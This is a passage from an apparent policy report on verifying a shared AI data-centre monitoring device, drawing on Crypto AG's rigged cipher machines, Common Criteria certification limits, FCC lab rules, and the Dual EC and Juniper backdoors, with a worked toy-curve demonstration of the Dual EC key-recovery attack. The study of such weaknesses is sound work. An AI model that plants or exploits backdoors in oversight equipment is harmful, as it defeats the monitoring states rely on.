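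The service's leaders maintained that none of this was cooperation with the Americans, which gave them an excuse not to inform their superiors. The GPDel rejected that argument and held that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did, because both sides had acted by mutual agreement.

Only the head of the SND and one or two colleagues knew at any given time. In 2010 the service became part of a new agency, the NDB. Its first director heard about the weak machines that year but refused to accept a written note on the matter that staff offered him in 2017. His successor told the defence minister, Viola Amherd, in August 2019, after learning that journalists were investigating. None of her predecessors had been informed. That December the NDB found eight boxes of files on Crypto AG in a former wartime bunker, but the paper that went to the government a few days later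 still stated that hardly any official documents existed.

The Bundesrat, Switzerland's seven-member cabinet, accepted much of this criticism in its formal reply, *Fall Crypto AG* (2021). It agreed that the service should have informed its political superiors, but blamed officials who wanted to keep the operation secret and doubted that further committees would have helped. This is a fair point, but it does little to reassure a foreign customer. If a small group can hide an operation from its own ministers for 26 years, a minister's sincere assurance that a vendor has not been compromised is weak evidence.

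### Other Swiss suppliers

A customer who distrusted Crypto AG could have bought from its Swiss rival Gretag. That seems to have been a much better choice, because in the late 1970s the NSA could seldom read messages encrypted on Gretag's new machines. But both firms were based in neutral Switzerland, and a buyer had no simple way to tell which was safer.

Omnisec, founded in 1987, was another alternative. The GPDel mentions a Swiss manufacturer other than Crypto AG that sold insecure devices to the federal government, including its intelligence services, and to two large companies. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a commentary with a partial translation, identifies the firm as Omnisec, citing the Swiss broadcaster SRF, and names the bank UBS as one of the buyers. It describes the devices as deliberately weakened. The GPDel called them only insecure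 and did not say who, if anyone, had wanted them that way, so it remains publicly unsettled whether the weakness was deliberate.

The practice probably extended beyond Switzerland. In 2007 the defence ministry gave the delegation a fact sheet stating that many makers of encryption devices built in weaknesses for certain customers and that the United States and some of its allies were responsible, but nobody mentioned that one of these makers was in Zug.

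Crypto AG apparently never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities. The GPDel credits this partly to Swiss cryptologists, who could test the equipment and even influence its design because the company developed and built it in Switzerland. Crypto AG's customers abroad, reassured by Swiss neutrality, had bought encryption from a foreign supplier. The GPDel concluded that the Swiss federal government should never do so, and that its domestic suppliers should be demonstrably Swiss-owned.

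The Bundesrat thought it could follow the advice only in part. Officials used iPhones, and every product the government then used for information in its two lower secrecy classes came from abroad. Only one Swiss-controlled company still offered encryption products. Relying on it would create a monopoly, the company might go bankrupt, and no contract could prevent its owners from selling it to foreigners.

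### The successors' export licences

Because of the revelations, the government also had to decide whether Crypto AG's successors could still export encryption devices. One of them, TCG Legacy, received a general export licence in early December 2019. On 20 December, shortly after hearing about the coming press reports, the economics ministry suspended the successors' general licences. In February 2020 its trade office filed a criminal complaint over Crypto AG's earlier exports, and police seized nearly 400 devices. The cabinet then postponed its decision on 15 individual export applications until the criminal case was over.

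The GPDel considered the suspension unlawful and suspected that the ministry mainly wanted to avoid bad publicity. The Bundesrat replied that the ministry had reasonable doubts about the companies' internal controls. Prosecutors dropped the case on 8 December 2020. They assumed that the exported machines had been weak, but found that Swiss intelligence had cooperated with foreign services on a sufficient legal basis since 2002. On 30 December the trade office granted all pending applications.

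During the dispute, the trade office had asked whether anyone could check the devices made by Crypto AG's successors for tampering before export. The government's cybersecurity delegate answered that this would take a long time and was unlikely to produce reliable results. It was also unrealistic without the army's cryptologists, whom the defence ministry refused to lend, so he recommended skipping the checks. Switzerland, the state that knew Crypto AG's methods best, was thus unwilling to vouch for the devices on technical grounds.

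### What a neutral country can vouch for

When a government calls a vendor neutral, it may be referring to the law of the vendor's country, the firm's owners or the behaviour of that country's intelligence service. Crypto AG failed its customers on all three, for different reasons.

Swiss law makes it a crime, in certain circumstances, for foreign services to spy on other states from Swiss territory. But the GPDel concluded that a foreign service may lawfully use a Swiss company to gather intelligence abroad if the NDB takes part. Swiss participation can therefore make an otherwise criminal operation legal. International law and export controls did not protect the customers either. The Bundesrat saw no breach of the 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality, because the relevant article deals with restrictions that a neutral state places on countries at war. Export controls covered only strong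 encryption, so a rigged machine could in principle leave the country with less scrutiny than a sound one.

Crypto AG had its staff, factory and address in Switzerland, but a Swedish businessman owned it until 1970, and two foreign intelligence services owned it after that. Even Swiss ownership might not guarantee a vendor's neutrality. The Bundesrat pointed out that a Swiss company with branches abroad may have to cooperate with the authorities there.

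The intelligence service is the hardest of these to check. As far as the surviving files show, the SND did not know about the operation until 1993. After that, it had an interest in keeping the machines weak because it was reading messages encrypted with them. Similarly, if a neutral country's intelligence service found a backdoor in a recorder in an AI data centre, it might warn both rivals, but it could also use the backdoor or trade it for something else.

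The Bundesrat reported hardly any reactions from other countries to the scandal and concluded that Switzerland's credibility had not suffered. This conclusion may be too generous, because governments whose messages had been read for decades have good reason not to say so publicly.

### Would disclosure have been enough?

One reply is that the operation abused secret ownership and is weak evidence against neutral vendors in general. If Crypto AG had been required to name the people who ultimately owned and controlled it, the CIA and the BND would have had to lie to a regulator or give up the operation. Disclosure rules have become stricter, and since 2019 Swiss law has barred most unlisted companies from having bearer shares. States that shared an AI recorder could go further and demand the right to inspect its vendor's accounts.

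A truthful register of owners would certainly have made the 1970 purchase harder. The agencies went to great lengths to conceal it, and Crypto AG could hardly have kept its customers if they had known. But the register would have shown nothing wrong during the 1950s and 1960s, when Hagelin really did own the company but was already helping the Americans read his customers' messages. After 1970, the weak algorithms came through Siemens's advisory board, American consultants and Motorola, none of which needed to own any shares.

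A useful disclosure rule would therefore have to cover everyone who designs, pays for or advises on the product, as well as its owners. It would also need an enforcer other than the vendor's own government, because when the Swiss police asked the right question about Crypto AG in 1994, another part of the Swiss state gave them a false answer.

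## Common Criteria certificates and the limits of mutual recognition

Many governments judge security products under the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), an international standard whose method does not depend on the vendor's country. Laboratories and certifiers evaluate firewalls, smart cards, printers and databases, and governments recognise one another's certificates. This arrangement is the nearest existing model for certifying an AI recorder that two states share, and it shows how far governments will rely on one another's certification.

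### One product's route to a certificate

Panda Security, a company in Bilbao, developed a program that records what other programs on a computer do and classifies them with the help of Panda's web services. A laboratory finished evaluating the program on 23 March 2018, according to a document in sec-certs, an online collection of security certificates.

An evaluation of this kind starts with a security target, a document in which the developer defines which parts of the product the evaluators will examine, which threats the product should withstand and which security functions it has. The evaluators ignore all other parts. A buyer of Panda's program would therefore want to know whether the evaluation covered the web services, because a fault in them could make the program misclassify its inputs.

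Developers can base the security target on a protection profile, a standard list of requirements for a class of products, such as firewalls. Panda did not use one, so it chose its own claims. It also chose an assurance level of EAL2, plus a requirement that the company have a procedure for correcting flaws. Assurance levels run from EAL1 to EAL7 and determine how much evidence the evaluators demand.

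Applus Laboratories evaluated the program and passed it on every requirement. The certifier was Spain's National Cryptologic Centre, which belongs to the country's intelligence service, the CNI. Other certifiers are also close to the security services or the armed forces. Common Criteria India's *International Partners*, a list of addresses, places the American certifier, NIAP, at the Department of Defense and the Swedish one at FMV, the defence procurement agency. In *US NIAP Overview*, NIAP's director, Rolf (2025), describes much the same process in the United States. A testing laboratory evaluates the product against a security target, and NIAP oversees and reviews the work before issuing a certificate.

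### What the evaluators see at each level

Each higher level requires more evidence from the developer. From EAL4 upwards, evaluators must also consider more capable attackers.

| Level | Main evidence added at this level | Attacker the product should resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Manuals and a description of the product's interfaces | Basic |
| EAL2 | An outline of the design and records of the developer's own tests | Basic |
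| EAL3 | A fuller design and details of security at the development site | Basic |
| EAL4 | A detailed design of each module and the source code of the security functions | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | A design in a more rigorous notation and evidence that the code has a clear structure | Moderate |
| EAL6 | A mathematical model of the security rules and a complete match between code and design | High |
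| EAL7 | A mathematical description of the design | High |

A higher level means that the evaluators examined the product more thoroughly, not necessarily that the product is more secure. A simple product with modest claims can reach a high level, and a well-built product may have only an EAL2 certificate because its vendor saw no reason to pay for more.

The largest step for detecting backdoors is from EAL3 to EAL4, because below EAL4 the evaluators do not have to see the source code. At EAL4 they get access to all the code for the security functions but need to trace only a sample of it back to the design, so they might miss a hidden command in the rest.

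The standard also does not cover the mathematical quality of cryptographic algorithms and leaves each national scheme to decide how to assess it. An evaluator could therefore have passed Crypto AG's H-460, whose weakness was in the algorithm itself.

The developer supplies most of the evidence for a Common Criteria evaluation. The evaluators check it for mistakes and try to attack the product, but the process is generally designed for developers who want their products to be secure.

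### Who pays

Developers choose the laboratory and sign the contract with it, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* explains. Panda sponsored its own evaluation, so it was the laboratory's customer. A laboratory that fails too many products, or takes too long over them, may lose business to a competitor. The certifier is supposed to counter this pressure. It licenses the laboratory, monitors its evaluations and can refuse to issue the certificate.

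That separation is narrower when the same company does both jobs. Combitech's *Current certifications* lists OpenText and Kyocera products for which the Swedish firm is both the certifier and the laboratory. The testing company atsec also has its own certifier, which has approved two of atsec's laboratories, according to atsec's *One Year of EUCC*. Accreditation rules require the two sides of such a company to work independently, but a foreign government would have to trust one company's internal barriers instead of relying on two organisations with different interests.

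The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security is part of an arrangement under which members accept foreign certificates. But it advises buyers not to rely on a certificate alone, and to consider the vendor's reputation, reliability and country of origin as well.

### What members promise one another

In May 2000, government bodies from 13 countries, ten of them NATO members, signed the Common Criteria arrangement (2000), the worldwide agreement on mutual recognition. The signatories included the NSA and its British, Canadian and Australian counterparts, so several of the agencies vouching for security products also had the job of breaking into them.

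Members agreed to recognise one another's certificates up to EAL4. Authorising participants issue and accept certificates, while consuming participants only accept them. Private certifiers are allowed, but a government must authorise their certificates before other members recognise them.

The promise has large exceptions. A member may decline a certificate if recognising it would conflict with national, international or European law, or for any use that involves classified information. The signatories also expected to handle some sensitive government systems under separate agreements. A recorder in a data centre that trains frontier models would probably qualify for these exceptions, so a state could belong to the arrangement and still refuse to recognise the recorder's certificate.

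The arrangement has no legal force. A member can leave by giving written notice. If the management committee cannot settle a dispute between two members over a certificate, either member may stop recognising it. A certificate is not a guarantee of the product by the certifier or its government.

Members check one another mainly when a new certifier applies. Experts from other members first follow an evaluation to see how the applicant works, which is known as "shadow certification". Every existing member must then approve the applicant. After that, members assess each certifier about every five years, in reviews that the arrangement calls voluntary.

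Such reviews can expose an incompetent certifier but are poorly suited to catching a disloyal one. An able certifier could report a weakness only to its own country's intelligence service while its procedures and paperwork still looked excellent. Reviewers also see limited evidence, because members share documents only as far as their national laws allow, and a vendor's secrets only with the vendor's written consent. A government that accepts a foreign certificate normally gets the public summary, while the laboratory's detailed report stays with the certifier.

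The encyclopedia article *IEC 15408* records criticisms that nobody in the arrangement controls how a factory makes the product after certification, and that no permanently staffed body monitors whether members comply.

### Why recognition shrank in 2014

A new version of the arrangement, ratified on 8 September 2014, kept mutual recognition but lowered the limit. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a summary by the German certifier BSI, members now have to recognise only product certificates for evaluations up to EAL2, with or without the extra requirement on correcting flaws, and certificates for products that follow a collaborative protection profile, which vendors, laboratories and governments from several countries write together. The old limit of EAL4 continued to apply to some existing certificates and unfinished evaluations until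 September 2017.

A laboratory can still evaluate a product at EAL5, but other members treat the result as EAL2 unless the product follows a collaborative profile. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, such a profile may include checks from levels up to EAL4. The new arrangement therefore still allows deeper evaluation if the members' experts have agreed beforehand what the evaluators will do.

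The governments that wanted this change, notably the United States, had practical complaints. When vendors wrote their own security targets, two firewalls could both have EAL4 certificates although the evaluators had examined quite different functions. Higher levels also relied more on the evaluators' judgement, so a laboratory in one country might pass a product that a laboratory in another would have failed. A long evaluation could end with a certificate for a version the vendor no longer sold. A collaborative profile deals with much of this by specifying the tests, so laboratories in Ottawa and Tokyo should examine the same functions in the same way and reach the same result.

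Vendors and laboratories had reasons to object. A company that had paid for an EAL4 evaluation would get less recognition for it abroad. New types of product often have no profile, and writing one can take years. A profile might also leave out the source code, or a security feature that only one vendor offered. Smart card makers had the most to lose, because their customers expect a chip to resist skilled attackers who have physical possession of it, and a basic evaluation provides little evidence of that.

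Supporters of fixed tests were right that they make laboratories easier to compare and let a member repeat a test if it doubts the result. But their critics were also right that fixed tests are weak against sabotage, because anyone designing a backdoor can read the published tests in advance and make sure the product passes them. An evaluator who is free to follow a suspicion might find something the tests don't cover.

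The arrangement has since grown. The *News and Events* page on the Common Criteria members' website records that Cyprus became the 36th participant in August 2025, shortly after Bangladesh and Ukraine. All three joined as consuming participants. Members also decided to limit the validity of certificates to five years, and began archiving older ones in June 2019.

Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019, though it still accepts them. Its National Cyber Security Centre said that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security as a whole, and that British buyers and developers had shown limited demand for such evaluations.

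### Europe's smaller circle

European governments had their own agreement, SOG-IS, named after a group of senior officials responsible for information security. It went further than the worldwide arrangement. Members recognised evaluations up to EAL4 for products in general, and higher levels in a few technical domains, mainly smart cards and similar hardware. A certifier had to qualify separately for each domain. The SOG-IS (2010) agreement includes an annex on these domains.

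Deep recognition required more cooperation than an exchange of certificates. European laboratories and certifiers working on smart cards met regularly to compare attack methods and agree on how difficult each one was. They could do this because there were few of them and most were bound by EU law. Despite this cooperation, researchers later found a serious flaw in chips with high-level certificates. Even within this group, governments had no obligation under the earlier SOG-IS (1999) agreement to recognise certificates for certain applications covered by national rules.

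The EU has replaced its members' separate schemes with its own, called EUCC. *EUCC certification scheme*, published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes it as building on SOG-IS, which 17 member states had used. Of EUCC's two levels, "substantial" covers the basic attackers considered at EAL1 to EAL3, and "high" covers stronger ones. According to atsec, the old national schemes have been unable to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026.

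EUCC complicated recognition outside the EU because it lets private companies act as certifiers throughout the EU, while the worldwide arrangement is between governments that each answer for their own certifiers. Before the scheme was adopted, Eurosmart (2023), a European industry group for digital security, warned that EUCC's international recognition was uncertain. It urged EU countries to keep to the worldwide arrangement until the EU had an equivalent agreement with other countries.

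Under rules the members agreed in 2025, the two systems coexist. A government that belongs to the worldwide arrangement can license a private EUCC certifier and supervise its work, so other members can hold that government responsible. Atsec's certifier works this way under the Swedish authority. In September 2026 the Dutch and Italian authorities explained their own approaches at the annual Common Criteria conference in Rome. ICCC's *Netherlands Update and Oversight on CCRA-Recognised Certification* (2026) announced a talk on how the Dutch government licenses certifiers and laboratories and concentrates its supervision on the greatest risks. ICCC's *Scheme Update of the Italian Certification Body* (2026) announced a discussion of the difficulties of licensing laboratories based elsewhere in the EU.

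The EU and the United States do not yet have a broader agreement on cybersecurity certificates. They committed in August 2025 to negotiate one, but in June 2026 the trade association DIGITALEUROPE was still asking them to launch a work programme. Its paper *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (2026) proposes starting with test results for a few clearly defined kinds of product, under an agreement that the two sides signed in 1998. This would be a fairly modest first step for close allies with decades of shared practice.

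### How China and Russia certify

China and Russia were not among the founders of the worldwide arrangement, the signatories listed in 2014 or the new members announced up to August 2025. Although both countries have national standards based on ISO/IEC 15408 (GB/T 18336 in China and a GOST standard in Russia), their own state bodies decide which laboratories may test products and which products pass. In Russia, these are mainly FSTEC, an agency under the defence ministry, and the security service FSB, which is responsible for encryption. One of the main Chinese evaluators is the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which outside researchers have linked to the Ministry of State Security.

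China and Russia have both asked foreign vendors for source code. Chinese rules for banks, issued in late 2014, would have required suppliers of certain equipment to hand it over, but regulators suspended the rules in 2015 after foreign companies and governments protested. Reuters reported in June 2017 that Russian authorities were increasingly asking to examine the code of firewalls, antivirus programs and encryption products before allowing their sale. The authorities said they wanted to make sure foreign spies had not hidden backdoors in the products. Cisco, IBM and SAP permitted such reviews, usually in secure rooms from which the reviewers could not take copies. Symantec stopped cooperating because it considered one of the laboratories conducting the reviews too close to the Russian government.

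Western vendors could hardly object to source-code review in itself, because they had long given their code to laboratories for EAL4 certificates. Symantec worried about who the reviewers might be working for. A reviewer looking for backdoors will also find accidental flaws, and could pass them to people who want to break into the product elsewhere. Russia also had a sensible reason to ask for review, since a state that distrusts both a foreign vendor and the foreign certifier has few other ways to check the product.

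### When the laboratory's country became the issue

The United States has since made the same objection to Chinese laboratories that test radio devices. Most devices that emit radio waves need approval under the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before they can be sold in the country. Laboratories measure the devices' emissions, and private certification bodies decide whether they meet the rules. The tests check for interference and similar problems, and would not normally reveal a backdoor. Until 2025, the FCC judged laboratories by whether they could test accurately and did not consider who owned them, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC bans 'bad labs' from certifying devices*.

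The FCC's order *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2025) means the commission no longer recognises a laboratory, certification body or accreditation body if a "prohibited entity" owns at least 10 per cent of it or can direct its work. Prohibited entities include foreign adversary governments and companies on several US security lists. The rule applies to laboratories in any country. Laboratories must declare that no such entity owns or controls them, and report every shareholder with 5 per cent or more.

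This is close to the disclosure rule that Crypto AG's customers lacked, but it relies largely on laboratories' declarations about themselves, and the CIA and the BND would presumably have been willing to file a false one.

FCC chairman Brendan Carr welcomed the first withdrawals in September 2025, arguing in an FCC statement that adversary governments should not own or control the laboratories that test devices for the American market. By 30 April 2026 the FCC had withdrawn or denied recognition in 23 cases (FCC, 2026). On the same day it adopted an order (FCC, 2026) that created a faster approval process for devices tested in what it calls Trusted Test Labs. These labs are in the United States or in countries that have suitable recognition or trade agreements with it.

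In November 2026 the FCC removed SGS-CSTC Shenzhen from its device testing program, as D'Attaray (2026) reported in *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake*. The laboratory is a joint venture between the Swiss testing group SGS and a Chinese state-owned partner, and SGS's neutrality did not offset the partner's state ownership.

By then the FCC had already gone beyond restricting laboratories by ownership. On 29 October it voted to stop recognising, from 1 December 2028, any laboratory or certification body in China or in other countries that do not give American laboratories the same treatment. Even an American-owned laboratory in Shenzhen would lose its recognition. Carr said that 82 per cent of electronics were tested in China in 2025 and about 4 per cent in the United States. ChinaTechNews's *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026)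 reports him saying that laboratories see confidential information about products "often months before the devices enter the market", and might let insecure equipment through or steal designs.

These arguments are mostly about what a laboratory could do, and they do not depend on proof that a particular one has cheated. China could make the same case against an American laboratory that had seen the plans of a Chinese AI chip.

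China's commerce ministry replied the next day. According to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026), the ministry said it had repeatedly proposed talks on a mutual recognition agreement but the United States had responded negatively, and it predicted higher costs and delays for American companies. Global Times' *China urges US to immediately revoke FCC restrictions on Chinese testing labs* (2026) adds that China had already taken countermeasures against earlier restrictions. All this happened within about a month of the Washington summit at which the two governments had agreed to talk about AI.

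The EU is considering something similar for cybersecurity certificates. Under a proposal of January 2026, the European Commission could designate a country, and the entities it controls, as high-risk suppliers. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Cybersecurity Act 2* lists possible grounds for this, including laws that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the state early. China has had such a rule since 2021. High-risk suppliers could not obtain EU cybersecurity certificates, act as certifiers or take part in European work on standards. The European Commission explains that certifiers could not approve these suppliers' products for mobile networks. The products' technical quality would make no difference. The same proposal would also allow international recognition of certificates, according to the European Parliament's summary of the bill, *Cybersecurity Act 2*.

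### Deep recognition in small circles

Governments have accepted more demanding evaluations from one another in smaller and more closely allied groups.

| Group | Countries | What members recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide arrangement in 2000 | 13 | Up to EAL4 |
| Worldwide arrangement since 2014 | 36 by August 2025 | EAL2, or a collaborative profile |
| SOG-IS | 17 EU members, plus a few other European countries | EAL4, and higher levels for some hardware |
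| United States and China | 2 | No common agreement on security certificates |

Distrust only partly explains the 2014 limit. The limit was also meant to make evaluations cheaper and more consistent, and a large group would struggle to keep its laboratories at the same standard even if every member were honest. Under either explanation, a government needs detailed knowledge of how a foreign laboratory works before it can accept a demanding evaluation from it, and rivals are reluctant to share that knowledge.

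India and Pakistan are a partly encouraging exception, and evidence that rivals can share a standard and a committee when little depends on the result. Both had signed the worldwide arrangement by September 2014, and India issues certificates, so in principle Pakistan accepts Indian certificates for ordinary products. Either country can still refuse the other's certificates for classified uses.

An EAL2 evaluation of an AI recorder would not require anyone to read its source code, and would consider only attackers with basic skills. The recorder has to withstand a foreign intelligence service, so States A and B would need something like EAL6 or EAL7, together with checks on the factory and on every update. The United States is not obliged to accept a certificate at that level even from Germany.

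## Validated products with hidden weaknesses: Dual EC, Juniper and ROCA

An evaluation at EAL6 or EAL7 would help States A and B only if the evaluators noticed the weaknesses that matter. Researchers with no official role have found serious weaknesses in products that reached the market despite official testing: a random-number generator that the US government had standardised, firewalls that had passed government validation, and chips with high-level Common Criteria certificates. The NSA very probably weakened the generator on purpose, while the chip flaws look like honest mistakes.

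### The master key in Dual EC

Encryption depends on secret numbers that nobody can guess. A computer collects a little true randomness from its hardware, and a pseudorandom number generator stretches it into a long stream of numbers. The generator keeps a secret number, called its state, which it uses to produce output and then replaces with a new one. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all later output, including encryption keys. A recorder in an AI data centre would need such a generator to create the keys that protect its reports.

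Dual EC is a generator based on an elliptic curve, a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, with all arithmetic modulo a prime number. A rule for adding points turns any two points on the curve into a third. Adding s copies of a point P gives sP. Computers can do this quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to find s from P and sP on a large curve.

The Dual EC standard specifies two points, P and Q. If the state is s, and x(·) means the x-coordinate of a point, then

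output = x(sQ), without its top 16 bits

s′ = x(sP), where s′ is the next state.

The number of points on the curve is prime, which guarantees that some number d satisfies P = dQ. For anyone who knows d, the output gives away the next state, because

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

An attacker sees 240 of the 256 bits of x(sQ) and tries all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 values for the missing 16. About half of the results are x-coordinates of points on the curve. The attacker multiplies each of these points by d, takes the x-coordinate of the result as a possible next state, and checks which state predicts the output that follows. Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, tried this with a Q of their own and needed only 32 bytes of output to identify the state every time.

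The calculation is easy to follow on a tiny curve, y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, with P = (5, 1) and no missing bits:

| P | 2P | 3P | 4P | 5P | 6P | 7P | 8P | 9P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | (6, 3) | (10, 6) | (3, 1) | (9, 16) | (16, 13) | (0, 6) | (13, 7) | (7, 6) |

The multiples of P repeat after 19 steps, so 20P = P. Suppose the designer publishes Q = (3, 1), which is 4P. Then 5Q = 20P = P, so the secret d is 5. If the state is 2, the generator outputs x(2Q) = x(8P) = 13, and its next state is x(2P) = 6. An eavesdropper who sees 13 takes the point (13, 7) and multiplies it by 5, which gives 40P = 2P = (6, 3). The eavesdropper then knows the state is 6 and the next output will be x(6Q) = x(24P) = x(5P) = 9.

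Anyone could find d on this curve by trying 18 numbers, but the standard's smallest curve has about 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, too many to search even with the best known shortcuts. Testing the output for patterns does not help either, because only someone who knows d can see the weakness.

The attack also works on real internet connections, which usually begin with both computers sending each other random numbers unencrypted. In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) describe experiments in which they and other researchers replaced Q in several widely used encryption libraries with a point whose d they knew. In most cases, a 16-processor cluster took between a few seconds and about three hours to break a connection, depending on how much output the library exposed.

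### How it became a standard

The NSA designed Dual EC and supplied P and Q. John Kelsey, who worked on the standard at NIST, the US standards agency, confirmed this after the scandal in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*. The generator went first to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where few independent cryptologists would see it. Kostyuk and Landau (2022) explain in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* that ANSI charges so much for membership that few universities belong, and that ISO admits only national standards bodies.

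By 2003 an ISO committee had drafted a standard for random-number generators without Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved it. According to Bernstein and colleagues, the United States objected to the whole draft and attached a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC. ISO adopted a version of the replacement in 2005.

In October 2004, Kelsey asked where Q had come from. Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, replied that Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key". Anyone who has that private key can calculate d. Johnson added that the designers could have produced Q in a way that avoided this, but that the NSA had rejected the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

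Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom had also understood the problem by January 2005. They applied for a patent on ways to use the backdoor and to prevent it. One remedy was to calculate Q from the hash of a published text. Anyone could then repeat the calculation and see that the designer had not started from a known d. The application went online in July 2006, but Bernstein and colleagues found that hardly anyone noticed it until 2013.

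Members of the ANSI group discussed the possible backdoor in 2005. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that existing devices already used them. NIST kept the points and added an appendix on how users could generate their own. But Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* (2014) points out that the standard also required the original points for validation under FIPS 140, the US government's security standard for cryptographic products. A vendor that generated its own points for safety could therefore lose government customers.

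NIST published the standard, SP 800-90, in June 2006. The part containing Dual EC later became SP 800-90A. Cryptologists in Norway and the Netherlands had already complained that the generator's output was slightly biased, which should have disqualified it. The generator was also thousands of times slower than the alternatives.

Shumow and Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, presented the backdoor at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They said that they were not accusing NIST of putting it there, and that they did not know whether the designer knew d. NIST told one critic that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and left the generator in the standard. Kostyuk and Landau point out that NIST asked whether someone had corrupted the algorithm, when it should have asked whether someone could have. Similarly, A and B would do better to reject any constant in an AI recorder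 that could hide a key than to look for evidence that it does.

A March 2007 change to the standard helped an attacker. The 2006 version let a product mix fresh input into the state with each request for random numbers, which often broke the link between the visible output and the next state. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* describes how the new version restored the link by adding another state update. The official reason was to protect earlier output if someone stole the current state, but Bernstein and colleagues note that a simpler and faster change would have done this without repairing the backdoor.

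### The NSA's role

Newspapers drew attention to the standard again on 5 September 2013, using documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. Ball, Borger and colleagues reported that NSA memos "appear to confirm" that the agency had engineered the weakness. In the memos, the NSA called its effort to get the standard accepted "a challenge in finesse" and said it had eventually become the "sole editor". Its 2013 budget request included the goal of influencing commercial encryption standards.

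NIST reopened the standard for comment within days and advised everyone to stop using Dual EC. NIST (2014) removed it from the draft revision the following April, citing its own evaluation and the public's lack of confidence in the algorithm. The final revision, *Recommendation for Random Number Generation Using Deterministic Random Bit Generators* (Barker and Kelsey, 2015), appeared in June 2015 without it.

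Dozens of validated products offered Dual EC, although cryptologists had assumed since 2007 that nobody would choose such a slow and suspicious generator. It was the default in BSAFE, a toolkit that the American security company RSA sold to software developers. Menn (2013) reported in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* that the NSA had arranged a secret $10 million contract with RSA. According to Computerworld, the report relied on two unnamed sources. RSA denied that it had knowingly used a flawed generator under a secret contract. Schneier's *NSA Spying* reproduces the company's statement that it had chosen Dual EC in 2004, when the NSA had "a trusted role" in strengthening encryption.

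It is well documented that the NSA wrote the algorithm, chose the points, opposed a safer way of choosing them and pushed for the standard. The claim that it kept d is an inference, because nobody has published d or a message that the NSA decrypted with it. Richard George, a former technical director at the agency, gave an innocent explanation in 2014. He said that the NSA wanted the generator for its own use, expected nobody else to want anything so slow, and was happy for others to choose their own points. A group of cryptologists writing in Notices of the AMS (2015) complained that another NSA official, Michael Wertheimer, had tried to suggest that there was no backdoor without directly denying one.

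George's explanation does not account for the validation rule or the NSA's instruction to Johnson. If the NSA had wanted only a sound generator for its own use, it would have lost nothing by using a Q that everyone could check. The inference that the NSA kept d is therefore strong, even without direct proof.

NIST recovered from the scandal better than Crypto AG did. Kostyuk and Landau conclude that it remains the only viable source of internationally trusted cryptographic standards, partly because it usually opens proposals to public examination and partly because no credible alternative has emerged. NIST admitted that it had relied on the NSA for elliptic-curve expertise that its own staff lacked. It promised to hire more cryptologists, name NSA co-authors and publish its replies to comments. In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, Kelsey (2015) thought these reforms might help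 but were mostly "not enough" to prevent another Dual EC without a change in the agency's culture. If A and B set up a joint body to write the standard for their recorder, the body would need experts who could reject either government's advice.

### Juniper's firewalls

Unlike the weaknesses in Crypto AG's machines, Dual EC's backdoor works only for someone who knows d. But someone who can edit a product's software can replace Q with a point of their own, as happened to the American company Juniper Networks.

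Juniper's NetScreen firewalls create virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted links between, for example, two offices. In October 2008 Juniper added Dual EC to the firewalls' operating system, ScreenOS. Juniper later said that, as precautions, it had generated its own Q and fed Dual EC's output into an older generator called X9.31 rather than using it directly. The second precaution would have hidden the pattern that an attacker needs.

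Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed the code from dozens of ScreenOS versions and found that the second precaution had never worked in the default settings. Both generators shared a 32-byte area of memory and a counter. Dual EC filled the area and left the counter at 32. X9.31 was supposed to overwrite that output in a loop, but the loop ran only while the counter was 31 or less, so it never ran. ScreenOS therefore used the raw Dual EC output as its random numbers. Several experienced researchers missed the bug even though they already suspected there was one in this short routine.

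Other changes in the same release made the attack easier. When a firewall sets up a VPN connection, it sends a random number, called a nonce, unencrypted. Juniper lengthened its nonces from 20 to 32 bytes. An attacker needs at least about 26 bytes of one output to recover the state, so the old nonces would have been too short. The new software also generated nonces in advance, usually before it generated the secret keys for the same connection. An eavesdropper who recorded only that connection could therefore often use the nonce to predict the keys.

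As far as Checkoway and colleagues could tell, Juniper's own engineers made all these changes. The combination may have been bad luck. The company has not explained why it chose Dual EC or how it generated its Q, so it is also possible that somebody knew the matching d from the start.

Around 2012, unidentified intruders got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q. They also changed the expected output in the generator's self-test so that the test still passed. From then until December 2015, Juniper distributed the intruders' version to its customers, including the US government. Whoever had chosen the new Q could presumably read the VPN traffic. A separate change added a hidden password that gave full control of a firewall.

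Juniper found the unauthorised code during an internal review and announced it on 17 December 2015. Its first fix only restored the old Q. After press coverage of the researchers' findings, it promised to remove Dual EC. Checkoway and colleagues then bought a Juniper firewall, installed a Q whose d they knew, and decrypted three differently configured VPN connections using only the recorded traffic.

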